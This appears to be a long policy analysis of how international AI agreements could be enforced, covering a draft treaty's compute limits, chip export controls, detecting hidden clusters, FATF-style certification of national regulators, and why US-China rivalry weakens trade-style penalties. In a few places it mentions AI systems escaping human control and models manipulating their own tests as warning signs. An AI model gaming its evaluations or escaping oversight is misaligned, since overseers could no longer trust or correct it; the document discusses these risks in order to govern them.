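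The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a level some existing models had already exceeded, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Members would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under Article VI, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to non-parties. They would also refuse to sell non-parties the equipment for making AI chips. Sales of that equipment between members would need approval from the treaty's Executive Council, because a country might join, build chip factories and then leave. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

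The restrictions extend well beyond AI hardware. Members would need permission to sell non-parties any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including those in smartphones. Staying out would hurt non-parties far more than under Belfield's plan, but members would also lose many more sales. Governments might be less willing to carry out such broad restrictions, as with general sanctions over wildlife.

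A non-party would gain access to chips by joining, declaring its clusters and accepting inspections. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. This would solve the problem that Kyoto had with Canada, since a country that left would lose what it would have lost by never joining, but only if the departing government cooperated. A country leaving to build a forbidden system would have strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters.

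Article XI would handle disputes in days, whereas a WTO case takes years. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then send inspectors, and the member would have to let them in within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

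These actions, set out in Article XII, include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could take them against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if there was credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. Members should first try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It would have to stop once the members certified that the dangerous work had ended, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. It could also stop if it decided for itself that the threat was over.

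The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself, as countries that lost disputes could under GATT. A member could still take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, but taking them against the United States or China could mean war. The draft's trade restrictions and dispute procedure are therefore credible mainly against other countries.

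### Chips that nobody can find

Withholding new chips achieves little if a country has enough old ones hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Records of who owns AI chips have a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a secret project would need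 far fewer than a million chips.

Satellites can find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. The table compares what can be learned from a site's cooling equipment with how quickly the site could reach the draft treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach it. The times in the table extend their calculation by assuming that larger clusters work just as efficiently.

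| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | About 1 day |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break the draft's limit in less than two weeks. Its electricity use would not stand out much either, since 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least as much power as a 100-chip site. If the owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

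Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, which would be very hard to enforce. AI chips usually last only a few years, so if members tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would gradually wear out. But before then, algorithms might improve enough to make the hidden stock sufficient for a violation.

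### Substitutes for withheld chips and models

In June 2026 a Chinese company released a model that it had reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips, according to AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. AEI thinks the model may match Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. If both claims are right, a country can reach the frontier in an important field without American hardware, and Belfield's 2024 view that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away looks too confident.

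But training one strong model is much easier than supplying a whole economy. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China are about one-eighteenth of the world's total. That count may miss smuggled chips, but China's share is small enough that it would still gain a lot from regular access to imported ones. Its small share would also limit how many chips it could spare for other countries excluded by an agreement.

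Models are easier to replace. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. He lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding tool Cursor among the Chinese models' American users. A country cut off from American models could also use Chinese ones, provided it had chips to run them on.

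These substitutes are good but weaker than the strongest closed models. In July 2026 the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a company's network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A gap like this may hardly matter for answering customers' questions or writing routine software, but it matters more to a government that wants the best available cyber defence.

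The supply of free models could shrink. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and limiting them to approved users. If it does, copies already in circulation will keep working but will fall behind newer models.

Threats to withhold technology also encourage countries to build substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the June withdrawal, CEPA, a Washington research organization, saw European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers. Members of an agreement would do better to save exclusion for clear violations, because it becomes less effective each time they use it.

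### Which countries have to join first

In the earlier model of trade bans, joining became worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. For chips, the number of members matters much less than which ones they are. Suppose advanced chips are worth V to a country each year, and an outside supplier can replace a share q of that value. If joining has a net cost of c, the country gains by joining when

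(1 − q) × V > c

If V were $10 billion and c were $4 billion, the ban would work as long as outsiders could replace less than 60% of the chips' value. If the agreement had a hundred members but none of them made chips, outsiders could replace nearly all of that value, so q would be close to one. The five supplier countries alone could bring q near zero, at least until other producers caught up.

The suppliers would lose sales because a ban on chip exports, unlike the ban on CFC imports, takes customers away from members' own manufacturers. Belfield expects the suppliers to accept the loss because they share a fear of dangerous AI and would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their own safety rules. That is plausible if all of them take part, but a supplier that held out could take the others' business.

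If China stayed out, the five could still exclude most other countries. The threat of exclusion would have little effect on China, which has been under chip controls since 2022, so members would gain more by offering it chips in return for compliance. China could also weaken the ban on other countries by selling them chips and giving away models, which would raise q everywhere. For now, its shortage of chips limits how much it could do this.

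The agreement would be much more likely to fail if the United States stayed out. The other four suppliers could in theory do the United States enormous harm, because American companies design most AI chips but depend on TSMC to make them. But Belfield attributes these countries' support for the current controls partly to their alliances with the United States, and those alliances would make them very reluctant to use the controls against it. As the shipping vote showed, the United States is also willing to threaten countries that support a rule it opposes.

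If both the United States and China joined an agreement, few other countries could realistically stay out. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the two control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They would still need the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. An AI agreement could therefore require countries with a set share of world chip production to join before it takes effect, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC consumption. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because China would probably object to its joining as a state.

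## Certifying countries' AI regulation and penalizing those that fail

If members of an agreement withhold chips from some countries, they need a way to decide which ones. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a country's regulation, rather than a single firm or product, meets an agreed standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this. No government has created one, and the proposal is now mainly a starting point for later plans, but it explains how a failed audit could lead to a trade penalty.

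### The International AI Organization

The organization would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, every country would have to license:

- the training and release of models that use more than 10^24 operations
- firms that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Data centres would have to account for every advanced chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, protect models from theft and report customers who trained frontier models. The licensing thresholds were only examples, but they would allow a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence to train a model large enough to require one. By the estimates in the previous section, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

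Auditors would then check whether a country had adopted the rules and could enforce them. The home regulator would normally inspect companies. A country without skilled inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its firms, but the country would still have to punish violations itself.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other AI inputs. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions of these bans. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to impose them. In the strong version, a country must write them into its law before it can be certified.

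Suppose a member sells $2 billion of chips a year to an uncertified country and $30 billion of AI products to certified ones. Under the basic version it can keep selling the chips, but under the strong version it would lose its own certificate for doing so, putting the $30 billion at risk. As with negative consensus at the WTO, the penalty applies unless governments act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that the strong version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

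The scheme leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect such AI to need separate rules. In 2023 this exclusion seemed to leave out little frontier AI, because American firms had invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues also thought arms control was too slow for civilian rules to wait for it.

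### Aviation and shipping audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. Because the FAA judges the government's supervision, even a careful airline can lose its American routes if its regulator is lax. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

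The International Maritime Organization audits its members in a similar way, and other governments again impose the penalties. They can detain ships from a country that fails to meet the standards or refuse them entry to port. Ships from other countries may also face expensive inspections and delays after calling at that country's ports. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of monitoring as somewhat more intrusive than setting standards alone. It would still be much less intrusive than sending international inspectors into data centres.

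A country that fails an aviation audit can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and the country resolved the safety concern.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better aircraft explain much of the decline, so it is weak evidence of the audits' effect. Aviation is also an easy case for enforcement, because a foreign plane has to land at an airport where officials can turn it away.

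### What others built on the proposal

Later proposals kept the idea of common standards but changed who would check compliance. Belfield's international AI agency would set standards and share AI's benefits, and countries might eventually let its auditors into their data centres. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying companies' management systems and individual products instead of countries, with governments recognizing one another's certificates. Microsoft's *Global Governance* draws lessons from ICAO, the FATF and other bodies. Microsoft employed two of the 2023 proposal's co-authors.

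Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit, but governments have moved more slowly. Three years later, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, were still asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

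### Wagman's case for copying the FATF

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. States developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Banks, like AI companies, compete across borders and can create dangers that no single firm can contain.

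Her plan starts with a few broad norms on risks that governments already agree about. These become criteria for results, since technical procedures would soon be out of date. Independent panels of public and private experts then judge whether states and companies meet the criteria. Those that do get market access and cooperation, and those that don't face growing penalties. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to back it.

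In a second article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) observes that neither government will hold its companies back if it believes the other is racing ahead in secret. But both would lose from an AI system that escaped control or helped somebody make a biological weapon, so they could agree on early warning signs without agreeing on privacy, censorship or military use. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. Specified work would slow or stop when the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards.

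Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the resulting losses large enough, that each side complies out of self-interest. This is the earlier condition G < p × L, which doesn't require trust. But the chance of detection, p, varies widely between her warning signs. Outsiders might notice a jump in computing power from chip purchases or new buildings, whereas only people inside a company are likely to see a model manipulating its tests. Wagman acknowledges that independent evaluators placed inside companies would not by themselves show Washington what Beijing was doing, or show Beijing what Washington was doing.

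### A lax regulator, from evaluation to listing

An invented example shows how a list of countries that fail to regulate AI adequately, modelled on the FATF's, might work. A small country has copied the international standard into its law and has one large data centre with 20,000 H100s. Its regulator employs three inspectors, who have never visited the data centre. The operator rents most of the chips to an unlicensed developer.

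The evaluation would take a lot of work. For the FATF's latest evaluation of Canada, assessors from six members and a regional body spent three weeks in the country, held over 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026). In the example, the evaluators give the country a good grade for its law. They then compare the regulator's records, which show 12,000 chips at the country's only large data centre, with manufacturers' records, which show 20,000 delivered. Nobody in the government can explain the difference, so the evaluators can give the country a low grade for effectiveness without finding the illegal training run.

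The country then has a year to improve, does nothing and goes on the list. Lax oversight had been saving the government $10 million a year in inspection costs and bringing in another $6 million in tax from customers who wanted to avoid scrutiny. After the listing, foreign customers leave and suppliers stop delivering chips, which costs the government $24 million a year in tax. That is more than the $16 million it gained from lax oversight, so it would now be better off reforming. But if companies react only half as strongly, the government loses $12 million and is still better off keeping lax oversight with its three inspectors.

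Timing is a bigger problem. The FATF published its report on Canada ten months after the visit. If a year of observation followed, the country in the example would go on the list about 22 months after its visit. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the licensing threshold, in about two months, so the developer could finish eleven such runs before the listing. An AI list would need a faster first step, such as halting chip deliveries as soon as evaluators found that the records did not match.

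### Companies in the role of banks

The Financial Action Task Force's grey list hurts countries because thousands of banks fear fines and earn little from small countries, so they do less business with those on the list. A similar list of countries with inadequate AI regulation would need companies with similar reasons to pull back.

Chip sellers have the most power but the least reason to use it voluntarily. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, an order for 20,000 is worth more than $600 million. A bank may close an account that earns it $300,000 a year as a precaution, but a chip seller is unlikely to turn down a $600 million order unless the law forbids the sale. Export licensing is the obvious way for governments to block such sales.

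Cloud providers are closer to banks. They have many small customers and already keep records of who pays for what. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers them as intermediaries in AI regulation. A provider might drop customers in a listed country if checking them cost more than those customers paid. But it would do so only if it feared penalties like those TD Bank paid over money laundering, and there are not yet penalties on that scale for overlooking a dangerous training run. If governments introduced them, providers might also cut off hospitals and universities to be safe. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 likewise cut off users whom the government had not meant to exclude.

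Insurers could charge more to cover data centres in listed countries, and would have more reason to if governments made developers liable for harm, as Trager and colleagues recommend. But developers could go without insurance unless the law required it. Insurers also cap their payouts, so a catastrophe might cost an insurer no more than a large fire would.

Investors and lenders seem the most likely to act on their own. A data centre is expensive and needs new chips every few years, so lenders would worry if a listing threatened its supply of them. Raising the interest rate on a $600 million loan by two percentage points would cost the operator an extra $12 million a year, though a state-owned bank could still lend at the old rate.

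A list without legal force would therefore probably achieve little. Governments would first have to restrict chip sales and penalize careless cloud providers, and lenders and insurers might then follow. But ministers could easily exempt a friendly country from the chip restrictions by granting it an export licence, whereas they can't stop banks from reacting to the FATF's list.

### No agreed standard

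The FATF's evaluators assess countries against 40 Recommendations, but AI has no equivalent standard. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. If auditors applied a strict standard now, many countries would fail, but a standard that most could pass would change very little.

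Rival standards could also emerge. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in China and without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). If it issued certificates, a country that failed one certifier's audit could apply to the other.

Trager and colleagues reply that a few major countries could begin with a very partial agreement. There is some basis for such an agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that governments and companies with very different approaches increasingly accept that somebody should test models for a few specific dangers before release. Rules in China, California and New York also call for developers to report serious incidents.

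Wagman proposes judging countries' regulation by its results, so that governments wouldn't have to agree on every technical method. This works for anti-money-laundering rules, because evaluators can count convictions and confiscated assets. It is harder for rare catastrophes, because a country that has had no AI disaster may have excellent regulators or may just have been lucky. Evaluators would still have to look at how its regulators work.

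### AI hidden inside goods

The proposed import ban would cover goods developed with AI from an uncertified country, even if the goods contained no AI. Customs officers would find these goods as hard to identify as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's Parties decided not to ban.

Trager and colleagues suggest tracing each product through its supply chain, as the Forest Stewardship Council does for timber. Certified and uncertified planks look alike, so the council requires every company that handles the wood to have a certificate. Existing techniques can also mark digital files to show who owns them and reveal tampering. But timber companies join because certified wood can sell for more, whereas a firm that had used a banned model would want to hide that and could easily leave the model out of its records.

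It is also less certain that WTO rules would allow a ban on such goods. Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with those rules, since governments may act to protect safety and security. But they add that the relevant exceptions usually concern the final product and only "arguably" cover how a company made it. The ban would be far easier to enforce against models and AI services sold openly under their own names, so governments would do better to start with those.

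### Evaluating the leading states

A small number of companies have much of the expertise needed to write AI standards, and most of them are in the countries that most need watching. Those countries would not want foreign evaluators to learn how their best models work. Trager and colleagues therefore leave the inspection of companies to home regulators, who would guard against leaks. They also suggest reserving seats on the board for the most advanced states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

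These arrangements might persuade the United States and China to take part, but evaluators would then depend on what American and Chinese regulators chose to tell them. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections and said that a notice from the building's owner would not have the same credibility. They use the remark to explain why small states might welcome outside monitoring, but it applies at least as well to large states.

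In reply, they propose borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling secret intelligence. States could brief the director and a few trusted staff in private, and the organization could punish leaks. A state could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it, though others might then be harder to convince. They admit that these steps would not fully solve the problem.

Peer reviewers can criticize a leading state, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did when it gave the United States low grades on the transparency of company ownership. But those evaluators could read American company law for themselves. AI evaluators would not be able to independently check a model that only its developer can access.

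### Government projects

Governments could escape the scheme by moving work into areas it excludes. If the country in the example transferred its data centre to the defence ministry, evaluators would lose the right to ask about it. The EU's AI Act already has a similar exception for systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions across its sample. Governments often keep their rules for these fields secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

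Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules would still influence military AI, since armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers, and that the methods could later help with military agreements. The first claim is reasonable if a defence ministry buys a model that a licensed company has already tested, but it does not apply if the ministry trains its own.

A chip register could narrow the gap. Each government would declare how many chips it had moved to excluded sites, and members could stop deliveries if the number grew too quickly. But the declaration would reveal the size of a government's military programme, so the governments with the largest programmes would be the least willing to declare.

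## Why strategic rivalry weakens the analogy with trade and environmental treaties

A government that refuses to declare its military chips is usually worried about what a rival would do with the information. Few of the agreements described so far had to overcome that worry, since no country expected to dominate another by making more CFCs or selling more crocodile skins. The case for copying their tools to AI is an argument from analogy:

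1. Trade bans, suspensions, authorized retaliation and public lists have made compliance pay in other fields.
2. AI obligations present governments with a similar balance of gain and loss.
3. The same tools would therefore make compliance with an AI agreement pay.

The record partly supports the opening claim. The tools worked best on countries that depended on foreign trade or foreign banks and had little to gain by holding out. The argument therefore depends on whether countries would face a similar balance of gain and loss if they held out against an AI agreement. Rivalry between the United States and China makes that doubtful, though much more so for some obligations than for others.

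### A prize larger than the penalty

A government that breaks a trade rule usually wants to protect an industry or win votes. Congress gave up meat labels when faced with retaliation worth roughly US$1 billion a year. A government that breaks a limit on AI training may hope for a lasting military or economic lead, and a penalty of that size would hardly affect its decision. According to Common Dreams, President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins." A leader who believed this literally would accept almost any loss of trade, because the winner could renegotiate trade terms later.

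Nobody knows, however, whether a lead in AI would last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Both leading AI powers also still respond to economic pressure. After Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, China extended the suspension of its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports and preserved the trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

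But a short lead in AI could grow in a way that a lead in bombs did not. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. A government could be tempted by this prospect even if it thought it unlikely. A 5% chance of an advantage worth $5 trillion has an expected value of $250 billion, far more than any retaliation the WTO has authorized. China's restraint over minerals is also evidence only about trade, because China was preserving a truce it wanted to keep and did not slow its AI development in return for anything.

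### Penalties that arrive too late

Enforcement in other fields tends to take years, but an AI project can take months. The figures for data centres and the American lead come from Finke.

| Process | Months |
|---|---|
| WTO case that uses every step and the maximum time limits | About 34 |
| WTO meat-labelling case, from complaint to repeal | 84 |
| Grey-listing, from evaluators' visit to listing (Canada's timetable plus a year of observation) | About 22 |
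| Kyoto's second period, from its first day to the deadline for covering a shortfall | About 128 |
| CITES and Mexico, from the request for a plan to the suspension | 4 |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far | About 4 |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 |
| American lead over China in AI models | About 7 |

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though he was explaining why he did not want to open up American AI work to China. Even his figure is about half the length of a full WTO case. If the United States kept to a cap on training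 while China secretly carried on at its usual pace, China would catch up in about seven months on Finke's figure, probably before a WTO panel had finished its report.

The compliance condition used so far handles delay by discounting, which misses most of the problem. At 10% a year, a two-year delay takes only 17% off the present value of a penalty. The greater risk is that the violator finishes its project before the penalty starts. It may then no longer need what the others are withholding, or they may no longer dare to withhold it. If the penalty ends when the project succeeds, compliance pays only when

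G < p × c × ℓ × (m − d)

where ℓ is the violator's loss for each month of the penalty, m is the number of months the project takes, and d is the number of months before the penalty starts. As before, G is the gain, p is the chance of being caught, and c is the chance that others carry out their threat. If d is as long as m or longer, the violator loses nothing, however large ℓ may be.

Suppose a project takes 12 months and is worth $40 billion to the government behind it. The penalty would cost that government $10 billion a month. There is an 80% chance that the government is caught and a 75% chance that the other members then act, so its expected loss is $6 billion a month.

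| Penalty starts after | Months of penalty before the project finishes | Expected loss ($ billion) | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| 4 months | 8 | 48 | Yes |
| 6 months | 6 | 36 | No |
| 10 months | 2 | 12 | No |
| 22 months | 0 | 0 | No |

The penalty has to start within about five months. Doubling it to $20 billion a month would extend that deadline to nearly nine months, but a penalty that started after the twelfth month would not help at any size. The government may also already own a suitable data centre and need only two months of training, in which case even a penalty that began on the first day would have an expected cost of just $12 billion.

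These results depend heavily on the assumption that success ends the penalty. If the other members kept the full penalty in place afterwards, a penalty that began in month 22 would outweigh the gain within another seven months. If they kept only a tenth of it, outweighing the gain would take more than five years. A model slightly better than its competitors would give a country little protection from sanctions, so a late penalty could still deter a modest violation. A late penalty would be least reliable against a project expected to bring military superiority.

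The members of an AI agreement could write a faster timetable than the WTO's. CITES took only four months to suspend trade with Mexico, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give an accused government days to explain itself. But a faster timetable helps most when the violator needs continuing supplies from other members. A ban on chip sales does little to a project that already has its chips, while a project that relies on rented computing power could have to stop the day it is cut off.

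### Damage that a penalty cannot undo

When Congress repealed the meat-labelling rule, Canadian ranchers could again compete for American buyers, although nobody repaid their losses. A government that has trained a dangerous AI model cannot fully undo that step. It can delete the copies it knows about, but thieves may have taken others, and the researchers will remember how they built it. Scher and colleagues consider losing control of an AI system a different kind of danger from misuse or mass unemployment, because the loss might be permanent.

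Penalties after the fact can still be useful for AI agreements, even when they cannot undo the harm, because they work mainly by deterring governments from committing violations. The prospect of prison prevents some murders, although a prison sentence cannot bring back a victim. CITES similarly uses trade suspensions to protect species that nobody could bring back from extinction.

Deterrence may have to succeed almost every time for the most dangerous AI systems. If ten countries could train a catastrophic system, and each had a 98% chance of complying in any year, independently of the others, there would be an 18% chance that at least one broke the rule in the first year and a 64% chance within five years. Yet 98% compliance would be excellent for a trade agreement; most estimates of compliance with adverse WTO rulings are between 80% and 90%. The Chayeses argued that a treaty needs only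 as much compliance as its members find acceptable. A few CFC violations merely slowed the recovery of the ozone layer, but even one violation involving the most dangerous AI systems might be too many.

An agreement covering such systems would need some way to stop a training run before it finished, such as inspectors in data centres or chips that members could switch off. Penalties would be a backup. Smaller violations are easier to correct, since a government can submit a missing incident report and a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

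### Violators who are also the enforcers

Governments have escaped enforcement of existing agreements in different ways, and only some of these governments are great powers. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol never found China in noncompliance over CFC-11, Russia's allies kept Russia off the Financial Action Task Force's lists, Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeals process. The problem is more concentrated for AI, because the two countries with the most to gain from breaking a limit on training are also the two whose markets and technology would make a penalty effective.

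This may matter less if the United States and China can punish each other severely, because they might then not need a tribunal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The American restrictions of November 2026 put both sources at risk, according to The Straits Times. China can withhold minerals that American companies need for chips and military equipment.

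However, both governments are already using these threats for other purposes. The United States restricts chips to preserve its lead, whether or not China has broken any promise about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A threat changes behaviour only if the target can avoid the loss by complying, and China could not do so if Washington would withhold the chips anyway.

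For the threat to be useful, the United States would have to offer to relax its controls while China complied, which would mean giving up part of the lead it is trying to protect. China would similarly have to keep its mineral exports out of tariff disputes. Neither government has shown much interest in this. Smaller countries cannot enforce the agreement instead, because few could sanction either power without suffering more harm than they caused.

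### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Governments publish their tariffs, and factories that release CFC-11 leave traces in the air, but an improved training method may be a few hundred lines of code, which are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues propose banning some kinds of AI research and enforcing the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods sometimes work, but defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only after it had run for many years.

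Supporters of an agreement usually answer that it can regulate chips instead of ideas. Frontier training still takes thousands of chips in large buildings, and inspectors can count them without reading any code. This argument is strong when the agreement takes effect but weakens as software improves, because a training run below the compute limit can then produce a model that once required a run above it.

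Scholefield and colleagues report that proposals differ over how often to revise such limits. One would have the members meet at least once a year to revise them, while other researchers recommend a review "every couple of months." If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a run at the limit just before an annual review can reach a capability that would have needed three times as much compute at the previous review. With reviews every two months, it can reach one that would have needed only 1.2 times as much.

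Few treaties can change their main limits six times a year. Members of an AI agreement would have to let a technical body lower the limit that often without each parliament ratifying the change, much as the EU's AI Act leaves revisions of its threshold to the EU AI Office. A government that accepted today's limit might refuse to let foreign experts set next year's. Cheating would also become harder to detect, since each reduction would bring the limit closer to the size of cluster that a country can hide.

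### Retaliation in kind

A member could answer a violation by resuming its own AI development instead of imposing trade penalties. Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma relies on this kind of response.

The threat to resume training has advantages. A government can carry it out within days, without anyone's permission. Other governments will find it easy to believe, since many officials and companies would be glad to resume anyway. It also reduces the gain from cheating. A country that trains forbidden models for a year while its rival stands still gains a year's progress. If the rival notices after two months and resumes at the same pace, the first country keeps only a two-month advantage, which it may decide isn't worth having.

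If the threat to resume AI development fails to deter a violation, two countries are racing instead of one, and each has a reason to cut short its safety tests. Tariffs are a better punishment in this respect because an injured country can raise them for a while and then lower them, and trade can recover. After a few months of unrestricted AI development, both countries would have more capable models and better methods, which they would keep even after a new truce. Each round of punishment would bring the world closer to the systems that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

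False alarms could set off the same race. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concluded the other had cheated, an agreement that nobody had broken would still have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. Poor visibility makes such mistakes more likely, and a short deadline for responding leaves less time to correct them.

Finke would allow a controlled version of this response. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. His main example is a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. The notice period is about as long as the fastest construction so far has taken, so members should be free to act before the newcomer catches up. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. A short notice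 period may persuade a nervous government to join, because it won't be bound by the agreement while a rival overtakes it. But it also makes leaving easier for a government that has changed its mind.

A less dangerous response would come in stages. The injured country could first build data centres without training new models in them, then resume only the kinds of training that inspectors could observe. This would shorten the time it needed to catch up and give the violator a chance to stop. The violator might still see the construction as the start of a race.

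### Why rivals might comply anyway

All of these difficulties assume that governments want to win the race, but their leaders may be more afraid of losing control of AI. Suppose a government values winning at $1 trillion and would lose $20 trillion if an AI system escaped control. It should then hold back, even without a penalty, if it thinks racing carries more than a 5% risk of that outcome. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is $2 trillion, while at 3% it is $600 billion and racing looks worthwhile. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. A government that shared this view would have much more reason to comply than one that dismissed it.

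A country that stops alone remains exposed to its rival's systems, so holding back would make sense only if the rival did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as it is confident that the other will. Penalties therefore matter less than good information, and an agreement between two frightened governments could put less effort into sanctions and more into inspections.

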